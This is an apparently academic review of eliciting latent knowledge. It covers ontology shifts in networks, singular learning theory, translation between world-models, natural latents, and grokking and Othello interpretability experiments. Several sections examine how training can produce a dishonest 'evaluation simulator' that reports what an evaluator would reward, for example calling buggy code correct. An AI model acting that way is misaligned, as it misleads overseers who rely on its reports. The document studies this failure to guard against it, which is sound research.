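### A predictor with its own dictionary

Perhaps the predictor would do the translating itself. It could track gliders while they cross empty space and simulate individual cells where two gliders are about to collide. Switching between the two would require it to turn a glider into the right five cells and to recognise any gliders that came out of the collision. The reporter could then use this internal translator to turn cells into gliders, and apply its old dictionary to those. Staying honest might then require little more than learning where the internal translator is.

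ARC answers that training builds an internal translator only if it improves forecasts more than other uses of the same capacity would. The counterexample concerns cases where translation is more complex than either prediction mode. ARC finds it easy to assume that the predictor then does better by using the same number of bits for the new mode, until that mode replaces the old one. If the cell mode can forecast everything, the predictor no longer needs gliders or a way to convert them.

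That answer is convincing when the predictor lacks capacity, but less so when it lacks computing time. Simulating every cell in a large, mostly empty grid is slow, so a predictor with a time limit would benefit from treating distant gliders as objects even if it knew the rules for cells perfectly. ARC needs only one coherent case in which the internal translator does not appear, and it has one, but whether real networks resemble that case depends on what limits them.

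### Why one solution can suddenly displace another

How much of a new mode can appear at once depends on how networks learn. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, gives one account of why a learner might suddenly switch from one solution to another. It deals with models, such as neural networks, in which many different settings of the weights compute the same function. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, states that two models with similar loss can therefore differ substantially in their effective complexity.

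The theory measures this complexity with a number called the local learning coefficient, λ (unrelated to the penalty weight λ used earlier). *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studies a small network that has to compress six features into two numbers and then recover them. The network represents each feature as an arrow in a plane, and in many of its solutions the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. A pentagon encodes five features and drops the sixth, so the two numbers that describe the sixth arrow, and one other weight that belongs to it, can vary somewhat without affecting the loss. A hexagon encodes all six features and needs particular values for those three numbers. In simple cases like this, λ is half the number of independent directions in which a change to the weights raises the loss. The hexagon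 has three more of these directions than the pentagon, so λ rises by 1.5, from 7 to 8.5.

The theory's main result concerns a Bayesian learner. Such a learner never settles on one setting of the weights. It begins with a probability for every possible setting and revises all of them in the light of n training examples. The probability of the region around a given solution is then proportional to e^(−F), where F is the region's free energy:

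F = nL + λ ln n

L is the solution's average loss per example, and the formula omits some smaller terms. The learner favours the region with the lowest F. Since n grows much faster than ln n, loss matters more relative to complexity as the amount of data increases.

For example, suppose a simple solution has L = 0.30 and λ = 5, and a complex one has L = 0.29 and λ = 50. Their free energies are equal when 0.01n = 45 ln n, or near n = 48,600.

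| Training examples (n) | F of the simple solution | F of the complex solution | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3,046 | 3,361 | More than 10¹³⁶ to 1 for the simple one |
| 48,000 | 14,454 | 14,459 | About 156 to 1 for the simple one |
| 49,000 | 14,754 | 14,750 | About 56 to 1 for the complex one |
| 100,000 | 30,058 | 29,576 | More than 10²⁰⁹ to 1 for the complex one |

About 2 per cent more data reverses the odds between the two solutions. Neither solution changes at that point, and both free energies grow smoothly. The switch is abrupt because the odds depend exponentially on the difference in free energy.

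In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues state that, in general, the complex solution is favored once (ln n)/n falls below the gap in loss divided by the gap in complexity. The switch can therefore come very late when the gain in accuracy is small. If the complex solution above had a loss of 0.2999 instead of 0.29, the switch would come at about 7.1 million examples, perhaps long after training had ended. If the more accurate solution is also the simpler one, the learner should go straight to it.

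The new solution can also coexist with the old one instead of replacing it. A network that averages two solutions is itself a solution with its own L and λ. Suppose that averaging the two solutions above lowers the loss to 0.285, because they make different mistakes, and that their complexities add up to 55. The average then has lower free energy than the simple solution from about n = 34,900, and the complex solution on its own never has the lowest free energy. So the same formula can predict replacement or lasting coexistence, depending on how much combining the solutions improves accuracy.

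### Why gradient descent may behave differently

Engineers train large networks by gradient descent rather than Bayesian inference. Gradient descent adjusts a single setting of the weights to reduce the loss and doesn't compare the free energies of distant regions. It can stay near one solution long after a Bayesian learner would have moved to a better one, because a barrier of higher loss separates the two. Also, the n in the formula is the number of examples, not the number of training steps, which may reuse the same examples many times.

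In the polygon network, the free energy formula predicted that a Bayesian learner would switch from the pentagon to the hexagon near n = 600. When Chen and colleagues sampled from the Bayesian distribution, the switch appeared between 600 and 700, but they had not seen gradient descent make it. They conclude that Bayesian transitions and transitions during gradient descent need not be related, and propose the weaker hypothesis that whenever gradient descent jumps between two solutions, a Bayesian transition between the same solutions also exists. All the jumps they saw lowered the loss and raised the estimated complexity, as the hypothesis requires, although their fuller analysis was inconclusive for two of them.

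Other work leaves the connection about as uncertain. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) uses the theory to divide training into stages, but grants that the general link with Bayesian learning "remains to be understood". If free energy governed training closely, the difference in free energy between two solutions might predict how long a network takes to move from one to the other, much as energy differences help predict the speed of chemical reactions. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) found mixed evidence for this relationship in two small systems. Carroll and colleagues point to networks that never leave the simpler solution, although the theory predicts they eventually should. They also note that the trade-off between loss and complexity, as stated above, does not explain grokking,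 in which a network memorises its training data and later switches to a simpler general rule.

Sudden improvements may not need a Bayesian explanation. Gradient descent slows down near a saddle point, where the loss is almost flat but falls in some direction, and speeds up as it moves away in that direction. If a network passes close to several saddle points in turn, its loss will show long plateaus separated by sharp drops. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes this alternative and warns that a sharp drop in loss does not imply that any individual component changed abruptly. This matters for the sequence of reporters because, if the components grow smoothly, engineers who save the predictor often enough might still find steps small enough for an honest reporter to follow. The theory makes sudden shifts in a network's concepts plausible but does not show that they are common.

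### Four possible outcomes

The arguments above allow for four outcomes when a network learns a second method of making forecasts. The new method may replace the old one. The two may coexist, with the network averaging their forecasts on every input. They may coexist while the context determines which one controls the output, so that w becomes a function of the input, w(x). Or the network may integrate them through an internal translator, so that each can use the other's results.

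Experimenters cannot tell from average forecasts whether a network blends its old and new modes or switches between them. Suppose the old mode always gives an event a probability of 0.9 and the new one always gives it 0.1. A network that averages them equally forecasts 0.5 every time. A network that uses each mode in half of all contexts forecasts 0.9 or 0.1, which also averages 0.5. Experimenters have to examine individual contexts, and they learn more if they can interfere with one mode and observe the effect.

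| Outcome | Weight on the new mode | Effect of disabling the old mode |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 1 on every input | None |
| Averaging | Between 0 and 1 on every input | Forecasts shift wherever the modes disagree |
| Gating by context | Near 0 on some inputs and near 1 on others | Forecasts fail in some contexts and stay the same in the rest |
| Integration | No single weight describes it | Forecasts fail wherever the new mode relies on the old one's results |

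Gating and integration can look alike in this test, since both produce failures on some inputs and not on others. An experimenter can distinguish them with a further intervention, by moving a glider in the object mode and checking whether the cell mode's grid changes to match. If it does, the network has a working translator, and if it doesn't, the modes are running separately.

A probe alone could mislead the experimenter, because parts of the old mode may survive a replacement without influencing the output, and the probe could still read the old concepts from them.

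The outcomes also affect a reporter differently. Replacement makes its old mapping from the model's representations to human concepts obsolete, while integration may let it keep most of that mapping. Under averaging, it is unclear what an honest answer would be when one mode represents the diamond as being in the vault and the other does not. Under gating, a reporter can pass every test in contexts where the old mode is in control and still be wrong elsewhere.

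A network that eventually replaces one mode with the other still averages the two while w rises from 0 to 1, so a single checkpoint from the middle of training can't show whether both modes will persist.

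## What has been proved about translation and honesty

If a model replaces its concepts during training, anything that refers to the old ones, such as a goal or a reporter's dictionary, must be translated into the new ones. Peter de Blanc made an early attempt at a general procedure for this.

### Carrying a goal over to a new world-model

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose goal is a utility function, which assigns a number to each state in the agent's ontology. Suppose the agent models the world with classical physics and has to keep a region at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, that model may not contain atoms as well-defined objects, in which case the agent can no longer evaluate its goal. De Blanc rejects defining the goal only in terms of sensor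 readings. This would avoid the problem because the format of the readings stays the same, but they are only a proxy for what the builders want, and the agent might manipulate them.

The models here have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent takes an action x, the model moves to a new state, and that state produces a sensor reading. The matrix Tˣ gives the probability of each new state given the previous one, and the matrix A gives the probability of each reading in each state.

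Call the old model O₀ and the new one O₁. De Blanc looks for a matrix φ that turns each state of O₁ into a probability distribution over the states of O₀. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it maps to. He also looks for a matrix ψ that translates in the other direction (he writes it φ⁻¹, though it need not be a true inverse). A good pair lets either model stand in for the other. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there and translates the result back, it should get roughly what the new model predicts. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings:

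ψT₀ˣφ ≈ T₁ˣ and A₀φ ≈ A₁

Matching conditions apply in the other direction. De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as one becomes a worse approximation of the other. He then searches for the φ and ψ with the smallest total. (His printed formula for the total includes an extra translation in the terms for sensor readings, which does not fit the sizes of the matrices. The condition above follows his text.)

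In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, it sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program started from random matrices and improved them gradually. The best of ten runs produced this φ:

| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
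|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only new cell 5 has a utility of 1, so the agent still goes to the right end. The example is easy because a sensor identifies the goal. If the goal had been to stand in old cell 3, new cell 4 would have a utility of 1 and the middle cell 0.496, and it's unclear whether the person who set the goal would agree with those values. The translation also loses information. By de Blanc's figures, an agent that starts in the middle cell has a probability of only 0.276 of returning to it after a round trip from the new model to the old one and back, although he describes the round trip as close to leaving every state unchanged.

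He calls the method ad hoc and says it is computationally intractable for large models. He leaves continuous models, new sensors and time steps of different lengths to others. The method also needs both models written out as matrices, and nobody has such a description of a large network's world-model.

### When a translation must exist

De Blanc's search returns the best translation it finds, even if that translation is poor. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a good translation is guaranteed to exist. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ with a latent variable, a quantity in the agent's model that is not directly observed. Alice wants to be sure that whichever latent variable Bob uses determines hers.

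The answer depends on two conditions. A latent variable Λ satisfies mediation if X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known, so that Λ accounts for everything they have in common:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Λ satisfies redundancy if either observable alone is enough to work it out, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that satisfies both conditions a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately a natural latent, because two well-separated regions of the gas give almost the same estimate of it and their molecules are otherwise unrelated.

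The first theorem is that any variable satisfying mediation determines any variable satisfying redundancy. Once the value of the mediating variable is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, but f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) must still be equal. Two independent quantities are certain to be equal only if neither varies, so the mediating variable must determine their common value.

Alice therefore has her guarantee if her variable is natural, because hers is redundant and Bob's mediates. The second theorem adds that she has it *only* if her variable is natural. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, since X₁ and X₂ are independent once either is known. Alice's variable must therefore be computable from each of them, which is the redundancy condition.

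Real concepts rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove approximate versions, with errors measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. In their example, Carol will flip a coin in two batches of 1,000. She does not know the coin's bias and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, since the two batches are independent once it is known.

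Now consider the median of a batch, which is simply the side that came up more often. It is nearly redundant, because the two batches usually agree. If the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, tails could win a batch only if the number of heads fell more than six standard deviations below its average. The batches often disagree only when the bias is close to one half. Averaged over every possible bias, seeing one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the other. The approximate theorem then limits how uncertain someone who knows the bias can be about the median:

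ε(mediation) + 2ε(redundancy) = 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits

An agent that thinks in terms of bias can express the concept used by an agent that thinks in terms of medians, but the reverse translation fails because many different biases produce the same median.

This kind of guarantee is not enough for ELK because it concerns an average. A translation that was exact in 99 per cent of situations and no better than a coin toss in the other 1 per cent would leave an average uncertainty of only 0.01 bits, yet undetectable thefts could all fall in that 1 per cent.

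Many pairs of observables have no natural latent. Suppose two unreliable sensors each report "safe" or "stolen" and agree 80 per cent of the time. Neither reading determines the other, so the only exactly redundant variable is a constant, and a constant can't explain why the sensors usually agree. An exact natural latent exists only when the observables share something with certainty and are otherwise independent.

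The redundancy condition also rules out the hardest vault cases, because anyone who sees just one of the observables can in principle work out an exact natural latent. If X₁ and X₂ are camera footage from two different days, and a thief has left no trace in either, the diamond's presence is not a natural latent over them. The theorems therefore give more support to the hope that humans and models share ordinary concepts than to the hope of extracting a particular hidden fact. They also require the two agents to make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. A model that predicts much better than people will match their predictions only for some parts of the world.

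Even when a translation is guaranteed to exist, someone still has to find it, and that may take too much computation. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. They expect many kinds of mind to use natural latents where these exist, partly because different neural networks already seem to develop similar internal representations.

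### Why a capable agent must contain a world-model

A translation is useful only if the model contains something to translate. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proved that an agent that still makes good decisions after a wide range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment, which specifies which variables affect which, and how.

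The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's decisions. For example, suppose an agent should carry an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not. An experimenter tells it that some fraction of days will have artificial rain and the rest ordinary weather. If the agent starts to carry the umbrella when this fraction reaches 25 per cent, the probability *r* of rain on an ordinary day must satisfy 0.25 + 0.75*r* = 0.5, so *r* is one third. Enough such tipping points determine the whole causal model, apart from exceptional cases. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the shortfall. The theorem assumes that the best decision depends on the environment, and that the agent's decision affects its score but not the environment.

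The second assumption excludes agents that act on the world over many steps. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies such agents. The agent in the paper can pursue many goals, each a sequence of up to n subgoals, and its chance of achieving any of these goals is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

A typical goal is a bet about what an action will do. The agent has to try a door 100 times, and its first move commits it either to the door opening at most *k* times or to its opening more than *k* times. If the door opens on 30 per cent of attempts, an optimal agent bets on "more than *k*" when *k* is 29 and on "at most *k*" when *k* is 30. The point where it switches shows what it has learned about the door. In general, if P is the true probability that an action leads to a certain state, an outsider can estimate P from the agent's choices with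 an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this limit is about 0.24 for goals with 11 subgoals, 0.075 for 101 and 0.024 for 1,001. An agent that can carry out longer plans must therefore have a more accurate model. But an agent that only has to succeed at the next step needs no world-model, and these probabilities can't be inferred from its choices. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, but the average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

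The theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment, which a system watching a vault through cameras does not. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this assumption, but the goals still refer to the true state. If the goals refer only to observations, an agent can be optimal without knowing the hidden state. So an agent that succeeds at a wide range of goals about the diamond itself must know how the diamond's situation changes, while one that succeeds only at goals about the camera picture may not. This matters because developers usually have to base their feedback on what they can observe.

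*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) reaches a related conclusion for agents that do well on average rather than on every goal. When an agent sees only part of the state, different hidden processes can produce the same observable behaviour, so good performance does not show which process the agent has learned, though it does show that the agent's memory distinguishes between histories that call for clearly different predictions. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) also places the information in memory when an agent sees only its own trajectory. Nayebi adds that two nearly optimal agents with no superfluous memory must draw the same distinctions wherever these affect their decisions, though they may encode them differently.

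These results make it hard to claim that a highly capable general agent has no knowledge to elicit, but they show much less about the form of that knowledge. Richens and colleagues show that an outsider can reconstruct a world-model from the agent's choices, but not that the agent uses such a model to plan. The outsider also supplies the list of states, so the reconstruction does not show what concepts the agent itself uses. For example, in the Game of Life, a network that simulated cells and one that tracked gliders could make the same choices and yield the same reconstruction.

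The agent may also know little about rare events. For an outcome with a probability of 0.001, the error bound with 101 subgoals and δ = 0.1 is about 0.0047, nearly five times the probability. An agent could meet this bound without knowing that an unusual action disables the camera.

### Truthful and honest answers

Even if a model has learned the answer to a question, training may not make it output that answer. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) expresses this problem in causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with two extra kinds of node, one for an agent's decisions and one for the utility that training rewards. Arrows into a decision show what the agent observes when it decides.

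The first example is a system that answers questions about the weather from a report of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine influences these measurements but does not appear in the report. Since the developers can't observe it, their feedback can't depend on it directly, and the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to utility.

A change in conditions, such as a jammed wind gauge, alters the probabilities of some variables in the diagram. Friedl and colleagues call an agent robustly capable if it responds to every such change with a policy that maximizes expected utility.

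They use one diagram, M*, for the world as it is and another, Mᴬ, for the world as the agent believes it to be. An answer *y* to a question about a variable Y is truthful if Y really has the value *y*. It is honest if no other value is more probable in Mᴬ, given the agent's observations *o*:

Pr(Y = *y* | *o*) ≥ Pr(Y = *ŷ* | *o*) for every possible value *ŷ*, with probabilities taken from Mᴬ

A football referee whose linesmen are right 99 per cent of the time will sometimes repeat a wrong call from them, which is honest but not truthful. A referee who overrules a correct report because he wrongly believes his linesmen are bribed also makes an honest but untruthful call. The definition covers only the agent's best guess, so a vault reporter that was 51 per cent sure the diamond was safe would be honest if it answered "yes" without qualification.

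Theorem 4.1 shows that a sufficiently capable agent's honest policies are exactly its truthful ones if the agent is in a position to guess correctly. This means that its observations would be enough for anyone who understood the environment perfectly to determine the answer. The proof uses Richens and Everitt's 2024 result that an agent's beliefs Mᴬ approach M* as its decisions approach the optimum. The true answer has a probability of 1 under M*, so once the error in Mᴬ is below one half, the true answer must also be the agent's best guess.

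This seems to offer a way to train honesty, because developers can reward true answers even though they can't inspect beliefs. However, the first condition fails if anything relevant remains uncertain after the agent has seen all its evidence, such as whether a diamond is real when a fake would leave no trace in the model's inputs. The developers also need to know which answers are true.

### Two ways to train a simulator

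Friedl and colleagues examine this last requirement with an agent that predicts whether pieces of code are correct. An engineer evaluates the code, and the agent is rewarded when its answer matches the engineer's verdict. An agent that always predicts this verdict is an evaluation simulator, a more general version of the human simulator.

Suppose the engineer always overlooks one kind of bug, and the training data contain examples of it. For one such snippet, the agent thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that the code is wrong and a 90 per cent chance that the engineer will call it correct. Answering "correct" therefore has an expected reward of 0.9, and answering honestly has 0.1. Theorem 5.1 states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes like this during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes do not have this effect. If the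 engineer mislabels 10 per cent of snippets unpredictably, an agent that is sure the code is wrong still gets the highest expected reward by saying so.

Theorem 5.2 concerns training data without mistakes. Suppose the engineer labels 100 ordinary snippets correctly. After training, the agent receives 100 adversarial snippets, 40 of which contain a bug too subtle for the engineer to see. If the agent can recognise every bug, honesty and simulation give these results:

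| Code | True answers: honest agent | True answers: simulator | Answers the engineer would reward: honest agent | Answers the engineer would reward: simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Adversarial | 100 | **60** | **60** | 100 |

As with the two reporters in the vault, the training data cannot distinguish these agents. By Theorem 5.2, if the evaluator is perfect in training but makes mistakes in some other situation, a training strategy that does not favor one robustly capable agent over another may produce the simulator.

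### How far the impossibility result reaches

Friedl and colleagues call a strategy "indifferent" between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either one. The conclusion of Theorem 5.2 is therefore close to its premise. The proof adds that the simulator is among the agents that do perfectly in training, but it does not estimate how likely training is to produce the simulator.

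Friedl and colleagues make a broader claim in their abstract, that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on an agent's behaviour can be certain to produce an honest agent. But gradient descent might favour some agents over others even when they behave identically in training. If developers could show that it favoured honest agents, their strategy would not be indifferent and Theorem 5.2 would not apply. Christiano and colleagues tried to create such a preference by penalising complexity and computation time, and their counterexamples show how hard it is to know that a preference favours honest agents.

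Methods that use a model's internals may also fall outside the theorem. For instance, developers could use a probe to reject any agent whose answers contradict its representation of the code. Two agents with the same behaviour could then receive different feedback. Friedl and colleagues suggest research in this direction. The probe would help only if it tracked what the agent believes rather than what the agent expects the engineer to say.

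Friedl and colleagues also assume that M* and Mᴬ contain the same variables and that every question clearly refers to one of them, which rules out ontology mismatch. Theorem 5.2 shows a risk of simulation even when human and model share all their concepts, and there is no obvious reason why a mismatch would reduce that risk. The reassuring Theorem 4.1 depends more on these assumptions, because it compares the agent's beliefs with the truth variable by variable. If the model has no variable for "diamond", the definition of honesty does not apply to a question about a diamond. They ask what an honest answer would mean in that case, but leave the question to future work.

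## Experiments on small networks with a fully known task

Researchers train small networks on arithmetic, board games or simple physics to look for cases in which a real network replaces its concepts or keeps two sets at once. Because the researchers wrote the task, they know the rule behind every training example and the value of every hidden quantity, such as which piece is on each square of a board. Nobody knows this for everything a large language model is trained on. If two different world-models would both fit a small network's training data, researchers can check which one the network learned.

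### Addition on a circle

The best-known case is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a twelve-hour clock, where 8 + 6 = 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, wrapping around at 113. The training data contained 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all of these right but failed on the others. After about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to almost 100 per cent, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

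Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights how the finished network adds. It first turns each number into a point on a circle. The number *a* sits at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and the whole number *k* is called the frequency. The network stores the coordinates of this point, cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*). It then combines the coordinates of *a* and *b* into those of their sum:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

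sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

The network needs no extra step for the wrap-around, because a full turn leads back to the start. Finally, it gives each possible answer *c* a score proportional to cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is correct.

On a twelve-hour dial with *k* = 1, the number 8 sits at 240°, with coordinates (−0.5, −0.87), and 6 sits at 180°, with coordinates (−1, 0). The two formulas give (0.5, 0.87), the point at 60°, which is the position of 2.

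One frequency would not separate the correct answer from wrong ones clearly enough. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. But at frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. The network added up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 would score only about 1.4.

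To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the computation. The output depends on ten directions in the activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. When they kept only these directions, the loss fell by half. Removing them instead raised the loss from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

### Two methods at once, then one

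When the network had only memorised its training pairs, it must have answered them without the trigonometric method. Nanda and colleagues tracked the two methods separately by applying the same kind of removal to checkpoints from earlier in training. The "restricted loss" is computed with only the five frequencies that the final network uses kept in the output, and it measures how well the trigonometric method works on its own. The "excluded loss" is computed on the training pairs with those frequencies removed, and it measures how well the network can still do without that method.

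| Epochs | Trigonometric part alone (restricted loss) | Training pairs without that part (excluded loss) | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400: memorisation | High | Falls | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400: circuit formation | Starts to fall | **Rises** | High |
| 9,400 to 14,000: cleanup | Continues to fall | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

Throughout the middle phase, the network answered the training pairs correctly and its ordinary training loss hardly changed. But removing the five frequencies hurt its performance more and more, so it was coming to rely on trigonometry for pairs it had already memorised. Memorisation and trigonometry both contributed to the output in this phase. The network became accurate on unseen pairs only in the cleanup phase, as it lost the memorised solution. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all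 the weights a little at every step and so penalises solutions that need large weights. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, their networks did not grok.

The network replaced its first method with the second after a long period of mixture, which is one of the four possible outcomes when a network learns a second method. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to follow a network's concepts through training, because the new method took about 8,000 epochs to form, even though the jump in accuracy looked abrupt. However, the restricted and excluded losses both depend on the five frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues knew only from the finished network, so someone watching at epoch 3,000 would not have known which frequencies to measure.

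The memorised method is also much less well understood than the trigonometric method that follows it. In these measurements, it is whatever remains after the trigonometric part is removed. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) hypothesises that memorising and generalising circuits are the only two kinds that matter for the loss in modular addition. A store of memorised sums may not have an ontology at all. The experiment is therefore better evidence that two methods can coexist than that one set of concepts can replace another.

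### The clock and the pizza

Networks with slightly different designs may add in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call the method described above the Clock. It has to multiply the coordinates of *a* by those of *b*, which a transformer can do with attention, the mechanism that controls how much information moves from one token to another. They trained networks to add with a wrap-around at 59, and in some of them they held attention constant so that it could no longer do this multiplication.

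These networks learned what they call the Pizza. Instead of adding two angles, a Pizza network averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle. On the twelve-hour dial, the average of 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7, and the average of 1 and 1 lies in the direction of 1. Since 7 and 1 are opposite each other, both averages lie on the same line through the centre, as do the averages of all other pairs whose sum is 2. The network can therefore find the answer by checking which line the average is on, or, in the image that gave the method its name, which pair of opposite slices it falls in. The resulting score is:

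|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The first factor in the Pizza's score, which the Clock's score lacks, is the distance of the average from the centre. This factor makes the Pizza fail when the two numbers are opposite each other on the dial. For example, on a clock face, the average of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the average of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close.

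Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to identify which method a network used. In a network with constant attention, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores from a single circle, and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent. The network compensated for the weakness by running the Pizza on several circles with different frequencies, so that a pair that was nearly opposite on one circle was not on another. It got 32.8 per cent of the sums right with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three.

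The network also had three more circles, on which the difficult pairs lay close together. On their own, these circles gave only 16.7 per cent accuracy, and they played no significant role in the final predictions. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that they formed early in training to compensate for the other circles, and that weight decay later removed their function but left them visible in the activations. If so, a probe could detect a neat circle of numbers that the network no longer uses.

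The networks changed from Pizza to Clock as Zhong and colleagues gradually restored ordinary attention. They suggest that a network near the boundary could use some circles for one algorithm and some for the other. Their abstract mentions parallel implementations of multiple algorithms, but they demonstrated in detail only several copies of the Pizza side by side, so the idea that a single network runs both algorithms remains a plausible suggestion.

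Later work disputes that there are two algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both kinds of network follow the same procedure, in which each frequency narrows down the answer and the frequencies together identify it, roughly as the Chinese remainder theorem identifies a number from its remainders. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared the shapes that activations form in hundreds of networks. Both designs nearly always produced the filled disc of the Pizza, as did a trained Clock network downloaded from Zhong and colleagues. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

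Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues did find a different shape, a torus (the surface of a ring), in networks that receive the two numbers side by side instead of added together. A torus keeps the two points separate, with four coordinates (*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, *x*₄). Adding these in pairs, as (*x*₁ + *x*₃, *x*₂ + *x*₄), gives the disc, so they count the torus and the disc as one family. Researchers with full access to tiny networks and complete knowledge of the task therefore still disagree about whether two networks work the same way, and the answer depends partly on how much difference they ignore.

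### A general solution that does not last

In grokking, a general method replaces a specialised one, but the reverse also happens. Carroll and colleagues trained transformers on linear regression problems. In each problem, the network sees several examples of an input *x* and an output *y*, related by an unknown slope plus some noise, and must predict the output for a new *x*. The slopes in training came from a limited set. When this set was of intermediate size, the networks first behaved like ridge regression, a standard method that can estimate any slope, and later specialised in the slopes they had seen in training.

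A simple example with invented numbers shows what a network gains and loses in this way. With one input and a typical amount of noise, ridge regression estimates the slope by dividing the sum of all *xy* by the quantity 1 plus the sum of all *x*². In the example, every training problem has a slope of either −1 or 1.5.

| Examples in the problem | True slope | Ridge regression | Specialised method |
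|---|---|---|---|
| One, with *x* = 2 and *y* = 3 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Ten, each with *x* = 2 and *y* = 5 | 2.5 (never seen in training) | 2.44 | **1.5** |

The specialised method does better on the training problems because it can identify the slope from one example. But it can't identify a new slope, however many examples it is given. Carroll and colleagues attribute the late switch to the changing trade-off between loss and complexity that their theory describes, and support this explanation with estimates of the networks' complexity during training.

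This looks more like an ontological shift than the end of memorisation in modular addition does. A slope that can take any value is replaced by a choice between known problems, and a probe fitted to the slope might stop working. But "behaves like ridge regression" describes only the network's outputs. Finding out whether the network also stores an estimated slope, and what happens to that estimate later, requires examining the activations.

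### Othello and the wrong labels

Othello is a game for two players, black and white, on a board of 64 squares. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, the trapped discs are flipped to that player's colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves, without showing it a board or giving it the rules. It learned to predict legal moves, and they used probes to test whether it kept track of the board.

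Linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" did poorly. Non-linear probes succeeded, so the information was there, but apparently not in a simple form. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg instead labelled discs by whether they belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), and linear probes for these labels worked well.

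The following table shows how the two descriptions differ over the first three moves of a game. Black starts, and each of these moves flips the disc on d4 but not the one on d5.

| Position | Player to move | Disc on d5 | Label of d5 | Disc on d4 | Label of d4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Black | Black | Mine | White | Yours |
| After black plays d3 | White | Black | Yours | Black | Yours |
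| After white plays c3 | Black | Black | Mine | White | Yours |
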